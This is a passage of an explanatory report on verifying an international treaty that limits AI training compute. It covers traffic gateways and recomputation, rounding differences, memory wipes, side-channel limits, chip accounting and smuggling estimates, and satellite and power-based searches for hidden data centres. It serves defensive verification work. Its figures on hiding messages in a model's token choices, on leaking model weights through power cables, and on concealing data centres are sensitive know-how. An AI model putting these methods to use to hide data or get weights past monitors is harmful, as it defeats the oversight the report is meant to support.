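| Optical links between chips | gradients and other intermediate results | random samples | 0.2% to 1.5% |

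The first row is so cheap because text takes little bandwidth. Cankaya calculates that 256 chips of the H100 generation produce about 385,000 tokens per second. With the labels that AI services wrap around each token, one token takes about 250 bytes:

385,000 × 250 = 96 million bytes per second, or about 0.77 gigabits per second

A data centre with 200,000 such chips would send about 600 gigabits per second. Even if the real traffic were 100 times greater, the parts for the taps would cost about $885,000, compared with $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Nobody has published measurements of the traffic that leaves a large AI data centre, so Cankaya's factor of 100 is a guess.

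Taps on the outside cables record what the owner sends to the chips and gets back, but not what the chips send each other. Traffic between chips is harder to record because chips in the same rack often communicate over copper cables, and engineers cannot tap copper with a simple splitter as they can glass fibre. Google connects more than 9,000 of its chips in a single pod, so a complete frontier training run could take place without any data crossing a tap between pods.

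### One request, from commitment to comparison

Cankaya's overview follows a single request through the whole system. The gateway in the first three steps comes from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues published at Oxford in 2026.

1. A user's question enters the data centre through the gateway, and the answer leaves the same way. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message either. Some header fields have to be random. For these, each party's device supplies a number and the gateway combines the two, so neither party can choose the result.
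2. The gateway computes a hash for each group of packets. It does not interpret the contents, which keeps its circuits simple.
3. The hashes go to the verifier over an optical fibre. A glass splitter gives the owner a copy of the same signal, and the owner recomputes the hashes to make sure that nothing else is leaving. The owner also relays the signal through its own equipment, in case the gateway has hidden information in the light or its timing. A second splitter lets the verifier check that the relay changed nothing.
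4. The owner stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which job.
5. At any later time, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to an isolated auditing room in the data centre.
6. The owner supplies the traffic behind those hashes, the manifest entries and the technical details needed to repeat the calculation.
7. Three small clusters in the room receive the same data. The owner trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each cluster recomputes the hashes and runs the model again on the user's question. A party may use ordinary AI chips for the heavy arithmetic even if it does not trust them. A simpler computer then gives those chips the question but withholds the recorded answer, so they cannot just copy it.
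8. Each cluster compares its answer with the recorded one and checks that the job was allowed. The verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree, and both parties receive it.

The owner fails the check if it cannot produce the traffic or if the traffic does not match its hash. A different answer from the model is less conclusive, because a false manifest or a technical fault could cause it. Disagreement between the clusters also leads to an investigation. The parties have to limit how often the clusters may disagree, because a dishonest cluster could leak one bit of secret information each time it deliberately caused a disagreement.

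The same cycle works for training if the owner commits to snapshots and the clusters repeat the steps between them, but the taps then have to surround a much larger group of chips or record the very heavy traffic inside it.

The gateway has so far run only as a software simulation, at about 39 megabits per second. Other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, but those designs rely on one party controlling the device. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months. Their design does not cover the physical security of the data centre, which the whole scheme depends on.

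### The cost of checking samples

Checking a tiny share of the work can be enough, according to the same sampling formula used for altered chips. Cankaya illustrates this with zero-knowledge proofs, which he thinks could replace the auditing room. Such a proof lets the owner show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the model or the data, but producing the proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself. zkLLM, one such system, needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

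Suppose a data centre with 200,000 AI chips answers 17 billion requests a day with a model of that size. One hundred chips could produce proofs for about 11,000 of these requests, or one in 1.6 million. If every proof succeeds, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects the same assurance to take 1,000 chips, assuming that the computation needed for each proof keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in zkLLM's tests.

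Prohibited work at that level would occupy about 56 of the 200,000 chips. That many H100s would need more than a year to perform 10^24 FLOP at 16 bits and 40% utilisation. The owner would have a 5% chance of escaping detection on any one day, and less than a one-in-a-billion chance over a week. Sampling is therefore very likely to catch a long run that the owner disguises as permitted work, but it cannot detect work that never appears in the records.

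### Rounding differences between runs

The comparison in the last step is complicated because the same model can give slightly different numbers for the same question. Chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In the common 16-bit format, the next number that can be represented after 2,048 is 2,050. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which the chip rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 has the same result. If the chip adds the two 1s first, the total is 2,050.

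The order of the arithmetic depends on the type of chip, the software, and how the operator divides the model between chips. It also depends on the batch size, the number of requests the chips process together, which changes with demand. Changing the order usually alters the results only slightly, but it can occasionally make the model choose a different word, which changes the rest of the answer. In training, each step starts from the result of the last one, so errors can build up. Repeating short segments of training from committed snapshots limits this buildup.

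The verifier could accept answers that are close enough, but a dishonest owner can exploit the tolerance. If several words would pass the check, the owner's choice among them can carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues cite tests on a 30-billion-parameter model in which the checker raised false alarms at a rate of one in 10,000. The owner could still hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, this adds up to:

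200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, the owner could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy answering users and that the owner fully controls the answers.

Exact repetition would close the gap. Cankaya argues that the owner only has to log the chip type, the model, the software versions, how the work is divided between chips, and the batch size at each step. Software can then imitate the original order of additions on a different kind of chip. He has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters, using a program he has not yet optimised for speed. DeepSeek has published routines for its V4 model that give identical results whatever the batch size, reportedly with little loss of performance. Exact repetition therefore looks achievable for inference, though a frontier developer would have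 to accept strict logging and give up any routine whose order of additions varies at random.

### Spare time on an undercounted chip

A verifier can confirm by recomputation that the declared work is genuine and still miss half of what a cluster did. For example, the owner might declare 1,000 accelerators at 320 trillion operations per second each when they really perform 640 trillion. The verifier would then expect about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. The chips could finish that much permitted work in six months of running time, and every sample of it would match when recomputed. In the other six months, they could perform another 4 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for four secret runs at the draft treaty's cap.

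Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting to find gaps in the records of chip use. The verifier adds up the declared operations and compares the total with what the chips could have done in that time. But even honest operators' training runs commonly reach only about half of the chips' peak, so a verifier who expected much more would accuse honest owners. Baker and colleagues would therefore assume the best efficiency that operators achieve in practice, and help owners reach it.

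Checking recorded use against the chips' capacity still requires an agreed speed. If the verifier assumes 320 trillion operations per second, a dishonest owner whose chips run at 640 trillion can account for all the capacity the verifier expects. If the verifier assumes 640 trillion and the chips really run at 320 trillion, an honest owner cannot account for half of the supposed capacity.

Measuring energy use could help verify declared jobs without requiring the parties to agree on how many operations per second the chips can perform. The verifier could run a declared job alone on a few randomly chosen chips and measure the energy it takes. If the job takes 10 kilowatt-hours in the test, but the cluster used 20 each time it reported such a job, the chips were probably doing something else as well. This comparison assumes that the chips behave normally during the test, but an owner who controls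 the firmware might make them waste energy.

The meters also have to be in the right place. A few standard meters can measure a whole data centre's power use, but the reading includes cooling and other equipment, which the verifier has to estimate and subtract. Measuring each chip is more precise but may require changes to the servers. Baker and colleagues also propose that inspectors look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

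### Classifying work by its power draw

Power readings can also indicate what kind of work the chips are doing, since large training runs draw a lot of power steadily for a long time. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model types, using power, network traffic and readings from inside the servers. Those tests took place in a cooperative setting, and nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who disguises the work. No published study gives a false-alarm rate for detection from power alone.

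A classifier that is 95% accurate still mislabels about 50 of every 1,000 jobs, so classification is better suited to choosing which jobs to recompute than to proving a violation. It is also weak against an undercounted chip, because a secret training job running alongside a declared one may only make the declared job look more demanding.

### Proofs that memory and arithmetic units are full

A more direct method is to keep the spare capacity occupied. For memory, the verifier sends the server random data until no space is left, then requests randomly chosen pieces of it under a tight deadline. Random data cannot be compressed, so the server can return every requested piece only if it has stored all of the data. The deadline keeps the owner from storing the data elsewhere, because a server's own memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while memory in another server takes 1,000 to 2,000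 and a very fast solid-state drive takes at least 3,000.

During normal operation, the questions could cover the declared model as well, with random data filling the rest of the chip's memory. This would leave no room for the parameters of a secret training job. The method depends only on the chip's memory, which inspectors can check, and not on its speed.

Arithmetic units are harder to occupy fully. A research system called SAGE runs a calculation that uses all of a graphics chip's processors and times the reply. The deadline has to allow for the chip's speed, which the parties dispute. If the task takes one second at the declared speed, a chip that is twice as fast finishes in half a second and is free to do other work for the remaining half second. If the verifier shortens the deadline to half a second, a chip that really runs at the declared speed will fail.

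Proofs of memory are therefore more useful than proofs of arithmetic when the speed is in dispute, but they can miss a secret job that uses the declared model, such as generating trial answers for reinforcement learning, because it needs little extra memory. Permitted work also needs a constantly changing amount of memory for long conversations, so the random data would have to shrink whenever that work needs more space. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's by response time. His overview only sketches how to combine these proofs with the traffic records into a full account of each chip's time.

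Rounding differences depend on the batch size, so repeating a computation exactly shows whether the owner processed requests in the small, inefficient batches it declared. An owner could then no longer explain away spare chip time by falsely claiming to have used the chips inefficiently.

### Memory wipes

Filling the memory also erases its previous contents, so the verifier can do this at regular intervals to destroy the results of any secret training. An honest operator saves its work through the tapped cables before each wipe and reloads it afterwards. An operator training in secret would have to save the model's parameters the same way, and the taps would record them.

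The right interval between wipes depends on how much hidden capacity the parties fear. The 1,000 undercounted accelerators could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three months. A monthly wipe would limit them to about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is below the draft's cap on a complete training run but above its limit of 10^23 for post-training. A weekly wipe would keep them below both. With 10,000 such chips working together, the operator would reach 10^24 FLOP in nine days and 10^23 in less than a day.

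Frequent wipes are practical only if they are fast. Amodo Design reported a wipe time of 24 hours for a GB200 system, and at that speed a weekly wipe would take up a seventh of the owner's computing time. Cankaya expects wiping a whole pod's working memory to take only tens of minutes, and wiping the drives in its servers to take several hours. The owner could move the secret parameters from server to server ahead of the wipe, so Cankaya proposes either disconnecting the servers from each other during the wipe or using response times to show that no data is coming from another machine.

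### Blocking the routes around the taps

Traffic checks and wipes work only if the results of secret work cannot leave by another route. Electronic equipment gives off radio waves and sound, and power cables can carry signals as well as electricity. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (May 2026) examines how to restrict these side channels in existing data centres. Its author says the research took three weeks.

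The proposal does not try to stop every leak. It aims for a limit of a few kilobits per second, which is much cheaper to achieve. At 5 kilobits per second, sending a model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each would take more than three years. The limit follows from a standard formula in information theory:

**maximum rate = frequency range × log2(1 + signal ÷ noise)**

The verifier can lower the rate at which a hidden transmitter can send data by weakening its signal or adding noise. Limiting a channel one gigahertz wide to one kilobit per second requires noise about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. In MIRI's example, a metal enclosure surrounds eight server racks, and transmitters inside it fill the air with random radio noise. The verifier knows the pattern of this noise, so its sensors can subtract it and detect any other signal. Filters clean the power cables. The cooling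 water falls through the air in a transparent tank, and this gap interrupts sound and electrical signals in the pipes. Inspectors search the equipment for hidden transmitters.

The parts for eight racks would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000. The racks cost $4 million each, so this is 0.1% to 0.5% of their total price. Guards and inspections would add to the cost. A thorough search that involves taking apart ten racks could destroy equipment worth tens of millions of dollars.

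Power cables are the least certain part of the design. High-security filters still let low-frequency signals through, and by MIRI's figures the 64 cables of an eight-rack unit could together carry 640 kilobits to 4.3 megabits per second. At the higher rate, someone could extract the 70-billion-parameter model in a day and a half. MIRI would also add controlled noise to each cable, which it expects to reduce the rate to tens of bits per second per cable, or up to a few kilobits per second for all 64. Nobody has yet built a prototype of the complete defence or had a hostile team attack it.

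The limit also works only with exact recomputation, because without recomputation an owner could hide 40 megabits per second in the rounding of ordinary answers and would not need a side channel that carries 5 kilobits. Neither measure restricts incoming messages. Users' questions can contain almost anything, so Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to later research. A secret job could receive its instructions and some of its data in those questions.

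Even a limit of a few kilobits per second would let small results out. The low-rank update described earlier, with 100 million parameters at two bytes each, would take less than four days to send at 5 kilobits per second, so a weekly wipe could come too late. At 1 kilobit per second, it would take more than 18 days. But if the limit applies to each enclosure separately, an owner with ten enclosures could send a tenth of the update from each and finish in two days, unless the data centre's outer walls also block the signals.

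## Searching for undeclared chips and data centres

Network taps, memory wipes and seals only cover chips that the verifier knows about. A country could leave some chips out of its declaration and train on them in a building that no inspector has visited. The verifier can check for missing chips by comparing the number that factories have made with the number that owners have declared, but this may not show where the chips are. It can also search for the building, though it may find one site and still not know how many others exist.

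### Balancing the books

For a single country, the comparison is a stocktaking:

**unexplained chips = produced + imported − declared − exported − lost or scrapped**

Production should be the easiest figure to check, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few plants could check the counts of parts and finished chips against each other. For example, an H100 uses five memory stacks, so a packaging plant that received a million stacks could have made at most 200,000 H100s.

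No inspectors search for undeclared chips or data centres today. The best public count of AI chips comes from Epoch AI, which estimates sales from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). In the figures Koopmanschap and Barten used in July 2026, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips (78%) to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. In Koopmanschap and Barten's judgement, researchers could trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million chips unexplained.

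They call these units chips, but the units are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI says elsewhere that 300,000 H100-equivalents would be about a quarter of what China has bought legally or made itself, which implies a total of about 1.2 million, close to the 1.12 million above. The difference between chips and H100-equivalents matters to anyone searching for the missing million, because a million H100-equivalents could be about 440,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or more than 3 million A100s.

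Identifying a chip's owner does not establish where the chip is. Epoch AI does not record which country a chip is in, and it assigns rented chips to the cloud company, not the customer. The registered owner also may not be the party in control. CBS News reports in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) that at least two Nvidia customers based in California have Chinese owners.

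Timing adds another error, because chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not start running until months later. If factories shipped 12 million H100-equivalents a year, a one-month delay would leave a million of them between the factory and the data centre. Inspectors would have to count those chips on an agreed day.

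Even very accurate chip records could miss enough chips for a violation. Reaching the highest proposed cap, 10^27 FLOP, in a year would take 80,000 H100s, or 0.4% of the 20.2 million. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in the same time would take 80, or 0.0004%.

### Domestic factories and covert production

A country that makes its own chips can keep foreign inspectors away from the production figures. The verifier might then have to estimate output from the number of silicon wafers a factory processed:

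**working chips = wafers × dies per wafer × share of dies that work**

Suppose a Chinese factory processed 10,000 wafers of an accelerator with a die the size of the first Ascend 910's. A standard wafer holds about 124 such dies. The manufacturer knows what share of them worked, but the verifier may only be able to narrow it to between 30% and 50%. If the parties also disagree about whether the chip performs 320 or 640 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the two uncertainties multiply. The table converts the output into H100-equivalents.

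| Share of dies that work | Working chips | Counted at 320 trillion | Counted at 640 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 372,000 | 120,000 | 240,000 |
| 50% | 620,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |

The highest estimate is more than three times the lowest, although everyone agrees on the number of wafers. If a country declared 372,000 slow chips, the verifier could not tell whether the declaration was complete or left out 280,000 H100-equivalents.

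The choice of number format can double the error again. Epoch AI converts chips into H100 equivalents using their 8-bit speed, integer or floating-point, or their 16-bit speed if they have no 8-bit mode. Under this rule, an Ascend 910B, which handles 8-bit integers at twice its 16-bit speed, counts as about a third of an H100. If the parties decided that 8-bit integers were useless for training, it would count as about a sixth.

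Koopmanschap and Barten believe that factories for frontier AI chips are currently too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years. If a future threshold were low enough for simpler chips to matter, secret factories would become more practical, but they would still be easier to find than the small data centres that used their chips.

Diverting wafers from a declared factory takes much less effort. At the lower speed and lower share of working dies in the example above, one wafer gives about 12 H100-equivalents. The chips from seven wafers could perform 10^24 FLOP in a year, and about 830 wafers would fill a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would therefore have to count wafers as they enter and leave the factory, and compare the counts with memory deliveries and the packaging plant's records.

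A buyer could also order chips from a foreign factory through a design company that hides who the chips are for. US rules address this by requiring factories and packaging companies to get a licence before they transfer certain advanced chips from any designer that is not approved or authorised, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Officials now have a record of unfamiliar designers before the chips leave the plant.

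### What chip smuggling shows about the books

US export controls are the closest thing to a real-world test of chip accounting. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

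Epoch AI combined two calculations. The first starts from indictments and press reports, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI lowered this figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected cases, and arrived at 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales and gives 700,000. The results are close but not fully independent, because both calculations use some of the same reports.

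The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for a range of 10% to 80%. If all the alleged cases were real, the total smuggled would be about 350,000 H100-equivalents at a detection rate of 80% and 2.8 million at a rate of 10%.

One disputed case makes up almost 40% of the alleged total. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many were there. Two of the eight data-centre operators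 that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that the missing chips are equivalent to 111,000 H100s, enough to exceed 10^27 FLOP in a year. Their whereabouts remained in public dispute for about a year, even though Nvidia had its own sales records and access to Megaspeed's sites.

Auditors can also count the wrong machines. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro and a contractor showed auditors substitute servers and moved identification labels onto them. A label on the case is therefore weak evidence unless auditors also check the chip's own serial number.

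Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports a later and even higher estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which puts the restricted Nvidia hardware in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware converts this into 1.5 million chips if all were B200s, or 2.14 million if all were H200s. The B200s would have more computing capacity, equivalent to about 3.4 million H100s, compared with 2.1 million for the H200s. Both conversions assume that the power figure covers only the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips, so both counts would fall by about half if SemiAnalysis meant whole data centres.

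A treaty would give inspectors access to factories and declared sites, which the journalists and prosecutors in these cases mostly lacked. However, the smugglers were private companies evading a foreign government, whereas a government hiding its own chips could keep journalists away and alter customs records.

### Large data centres in satellite images

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests what an analyst can learn from ordinary commercial images. It examines a 100-megawatt data centre that the company Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before shows disturbed ground inside a new perimeter. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows parts of the foundations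 still missing, and the steel frame seems to have been close to completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images also made its original opening date, the third quarter of 2025, look unrealistic. The company later postponed the first phase to December 2026.

The other case is xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The analyst identified three electrical substations, cooling towers, chillers and gas turbines. The analyst put one substation's capacity at roughly 150 megawatts because it looked about as large as another with that known capacity, and the local utility's announcements later supported the estimate. Photographs from an aircraft showed 35 turbines when xAI had been offered permits for 15. Estimates based on the cooling equipment put the site's total power between 200 and 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. At 1.3 kilowatts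 per H100, including its share of the server's power, that range corresponds to 150,000 to 385,000 chips. Images can therefore expose a false building schedule, but they cannot settle a dispute about how many chips are inside.

In both cases the analyst already knew where to look. According to the report, ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres because the buildings can look like other large halls. Epoch AI's catalogue of large sites, which covers 15% of the world's AI chips, also relies partly on news and earlier research to find candidates. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss obscure sites, and that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing power (404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*).

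### The limit near 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten place the limit of reliable satellite detection near 10 megawatts, the power that about 10,000 H100s need. They rely on Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which sorts buildings into data centres and others. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

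Cooling equipment can help reveal a large undeclared data centre, but it is less useful for finding a small one. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel. The next table shows how the evidence weakens as sites get smaller. Its count of data centres comes from estimates by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and the last column assumes 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation.

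| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling | Data centres worldwide with at least this power | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large chillers | 335 to 1,325 | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | between 1,325 and 30,000 | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |

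A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in three days. The 100 chips in the last row, which fit into a 12-metre container, would pass it in about ten months. The 10,000-chip site would need eight years to pass a cap of 10^27 FLOP. Satellite searches are therefore much more useful for enforcing the highest proposed caps than the lowest.

The 10-megawatt figure is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that it rests on a single analysis, and four missed sites are too few to show exactly where detection begins to fail. They also do not report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres. If it did so for one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would give inspectors a thousand false leads. Intelligence services have better images, however, and might be able to find smaller sites.

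The limit also concerns power, and each megawatt supports more computing every year. Epoch AI estimates in *Google Omaha* that a Google site in Nebraska has about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment and will have about 2,300 in 2028. At the 2028 density, a 10-megawatt site would hold 23,000 H100-equivalents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a trend of 1.6 times more performance per watt each year, which would multiply the capacity of a 10-megawatt site by about ten in five years. A treaty that slowed chip development would also slow this growth, but only for chips made after it took effect.

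### Power records, purchases and people

An electricity company's records can reveal a possible data centre as a large load that hardly changes between day and night. Such a load is not proof, because smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines have similar ones. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. Small data centres are harder to identify, since a load of 0.1 megawatts could belong to any of millions of American businesses. The method also needs the electricity company's cooperation and fails if a site generates its own power. Even a large site could do this, since a hundred thousand H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate.

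Power figures are more useful when combined with sales records. US investigators suspect that a Bangkok company received about $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers. Grunewald points out that these would need over 100 megawatts, while all the data centres in Thailand together have only a few hundred. The comparison does not show where the servers went, but it gives investigators a reason to ask. Governments are starting to collect both kinds of data. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

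Baker and colleagues suggest examining the records of companies that supply other specialised data-centre equipment. An order for large chillers from a firm with no known data centre would be a lead. Baker and colleagues would also let inspectors visit suspect sites and check declared data centres against their building plans for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear plants. Employees can report a site directly, but a smaller site has fewer employees who could do so.

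If the methods work independently, their chances of finding a site combine as they do when inspectors sample several chips. Three methods with a 50%, 40% and 30% chance of finding a site would together have a 79% chance (1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7). These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The methods may also fail together. For example, an underground site with its own generator would escape both the satellite search and the check of electricity records.

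### Sites that a government hides deliberately

All of these estimates assume that the owner is not trying to hide the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a government hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They offer little evidence for either figure. No experiment has tested detection against a disguised data centre, and they list active concealment among the subjects they have not studied enough. Their only numerical bound on the size of a hidden cluster is the roughly one million chips that are unaccounted for.

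In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, the most detailed study of one hiding place, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examine a seabed cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would release 150 to 200 megawatts of heat. They calculate that in most open coastal waters the sea surface would warm by less than its natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C, so heat-sensing satellites would probably miss the cluster. Underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect it, usually inside the other country's territorial waters, and the hum of a transformer could also come from a ship or wind farm.

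An undersea data centre would be much easier to notice during construction than once it is running. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables such a site needs. Satellites can track these ships and monitor the few shipyards able to build the pressure vessels. Repairs would attract attention too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, and engineers fix many such faults by hand. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would more likely choose a mine or an ordinary industrial building. Those sites may be easier to detect once they are running, but their construction looks like any other building work.

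Intelligence services could narrow the range, but outsiders cannot tell by how much. Their record on nuclear programmes is mixed. Western agencies discovered Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow while it was under construction, and the United States, Britain and France made it public in 2009. In the 1980s, they largely missed a large uranium enrichment programme in Iraq. Inspections and a defector revealed its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

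Some intelligence tools work poorly on data centres. The heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building, so intercepting outside communications reveals little. Vibration sensors can detect underground cooling machinery, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Human sources can reveal a data centre whatever the size of its cooling plant, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that such methods could be ready in less than a year. It also proposes that international officials interview people who work in AI, data centres and chip production.

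### Chips stockpiled before an agreement

Once an agreement is in force, inspectors can follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to be necessary mainly at the start, if the tracking works. But the verifier knows least at that point, because millions of chips have already passed through server assemblers, dealers and cloud companies, which keep records for tax and accounting. Some chips have changed hands several times, and owners have thrown others away without telling anyone. A government that expects an agreement also has years of negotiations in which to set chips aside. A building or submarine cable finished in that time would not appear in later images as new construction.

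The IAEA faced a similar task in South Africa, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and disclosed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. Inspectors had to work out how much enriched uranium the country had produced since the 1970s. They found an apparent discrepancy, but after studying the plant's operating records they concluded that the declared amount was consistent with past production. South Africa had reason to help the inspectors because it had given up its weapons and wanted to be believed, whereas a country with a secret stockpile of chips would have no such reason.

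A hidden stockpile loses some of its value as chips break, because replacements would have to come from factories under inspection. But these losses do little to enforce a low cap on training compute, because a small part of the stockpile could exceed it within days.

The parties could improve the starting figures by collecting manufacturers' sales records and serial numbers before they sign. If a chip on a manufacturer's list had not been declared by any owner, inspectors could start looking for it with its last known buyer. Nvidia's list would be hard for China to falsify, and American inspectors could use it to trace chips that had reached China. The Chinese government could order Huawei to leave chips off its list, so inspectors would have to compare that list with the factory's old wafer records and memory suppliers' deliveries.

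## Judging a discrepancy and settling a dispute

Chip lists, power readings and recomputed jobs will sometimes conflict with the owner's declarations. Suppose a cluster used 8% more electricity in a week than its declared jobs should have needed. The owner may have trained a model in secret, but a faulty meter or a new version of the mathematical software could produce the same reading. The verifier must find out which explanation is right before accusing the owner.

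### Possible causes and follow-up tests

It helps to know which machines show the discrepancy and when it began.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in a chip, meter or network tap | affects one machine or one instrument | replace the instrument, then repeat the job on the same chip and on another |
| Rounding differences | small deviations in many jobs, in no consistent direction | repeat the job with the logged batch size and software versions |
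| Wrong conversion factor, such as the chip's assumed speed | same ratio in every cluster with that chip | test randomly chosen chips jointly |
| Changed software | begins on the date of an update | repeat the job with the old and the new version |
| Violation | remains after the other tests, or the owner cannot produce its records | check stored traffic against its hashes, fill the spare memory, interview staff |

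A dishonest owner can imitate the patterns that innocent causes produce. For example, diverting the same share of chip time in every cluster would look like a wrong conversion factor. Measuring the energy a declared job uses when it runs alone could distinguish the two.

Rounding differences can help test an owner's explanation for a discrepancy. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that accumulated rounding errors are a signature of the hardware and software that produced them. If an owner blames an update, the verifier can recompute the job with both versions and see which one reproduces the recorded numbers exactly. If neither does, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Cankaya demonstrated this for inference, so it may not work as well for training.

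When exact repetition is impossible, the verifier needs a tolerance based on honest runs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system in which a protected processor checks a sample of the training steps that ordinary graphics chips perform. Its designers measure how far honest runs deviate and then fix the tolerances. They require a new calibration if the chip family or the checking software changes, and at least a new validation if the training software changes. For one run, they put the chance of a wrongful rejection below 4 × 10^-100. That figure applies only to the setup they calibrated, so it would not protect an honest owner who had just installed different chips. They give no such estimate for two model families that had no separate test run.

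### One false alarm a day

Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 clusters every day, and the check wrongly flags an honest cluster 0.1% of the time:

1,000 × 0.001 = 1 false alarm a day

That makes 365 false alarms a year. If one cluster trained in secret for 30 days and the check had a 50% chance of detecting it each day, it would add about 15 real alarms. Only 4% of the year's alarms would be real. But those 15 would all come from one cluster within a month, whereas an honest cluster would raise a false alarm about once in three years. A cluster's history is therefore much better evidence than a single alarm.

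Some published detectors have higher error rates than this example. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a 1% false-alarm rate, which would mean ten false alarms a day among 1,000 clusters. The paper sets its alarm threshold using simulated power readings. To set one in a real data centre, a verifier would need readings known to contain no training, or artificial readings based on its own observations. If the owner supplied the supposedly training-free readings but secretly trained a model while recording them, the verifier would treat the power pattern of that training as normal.

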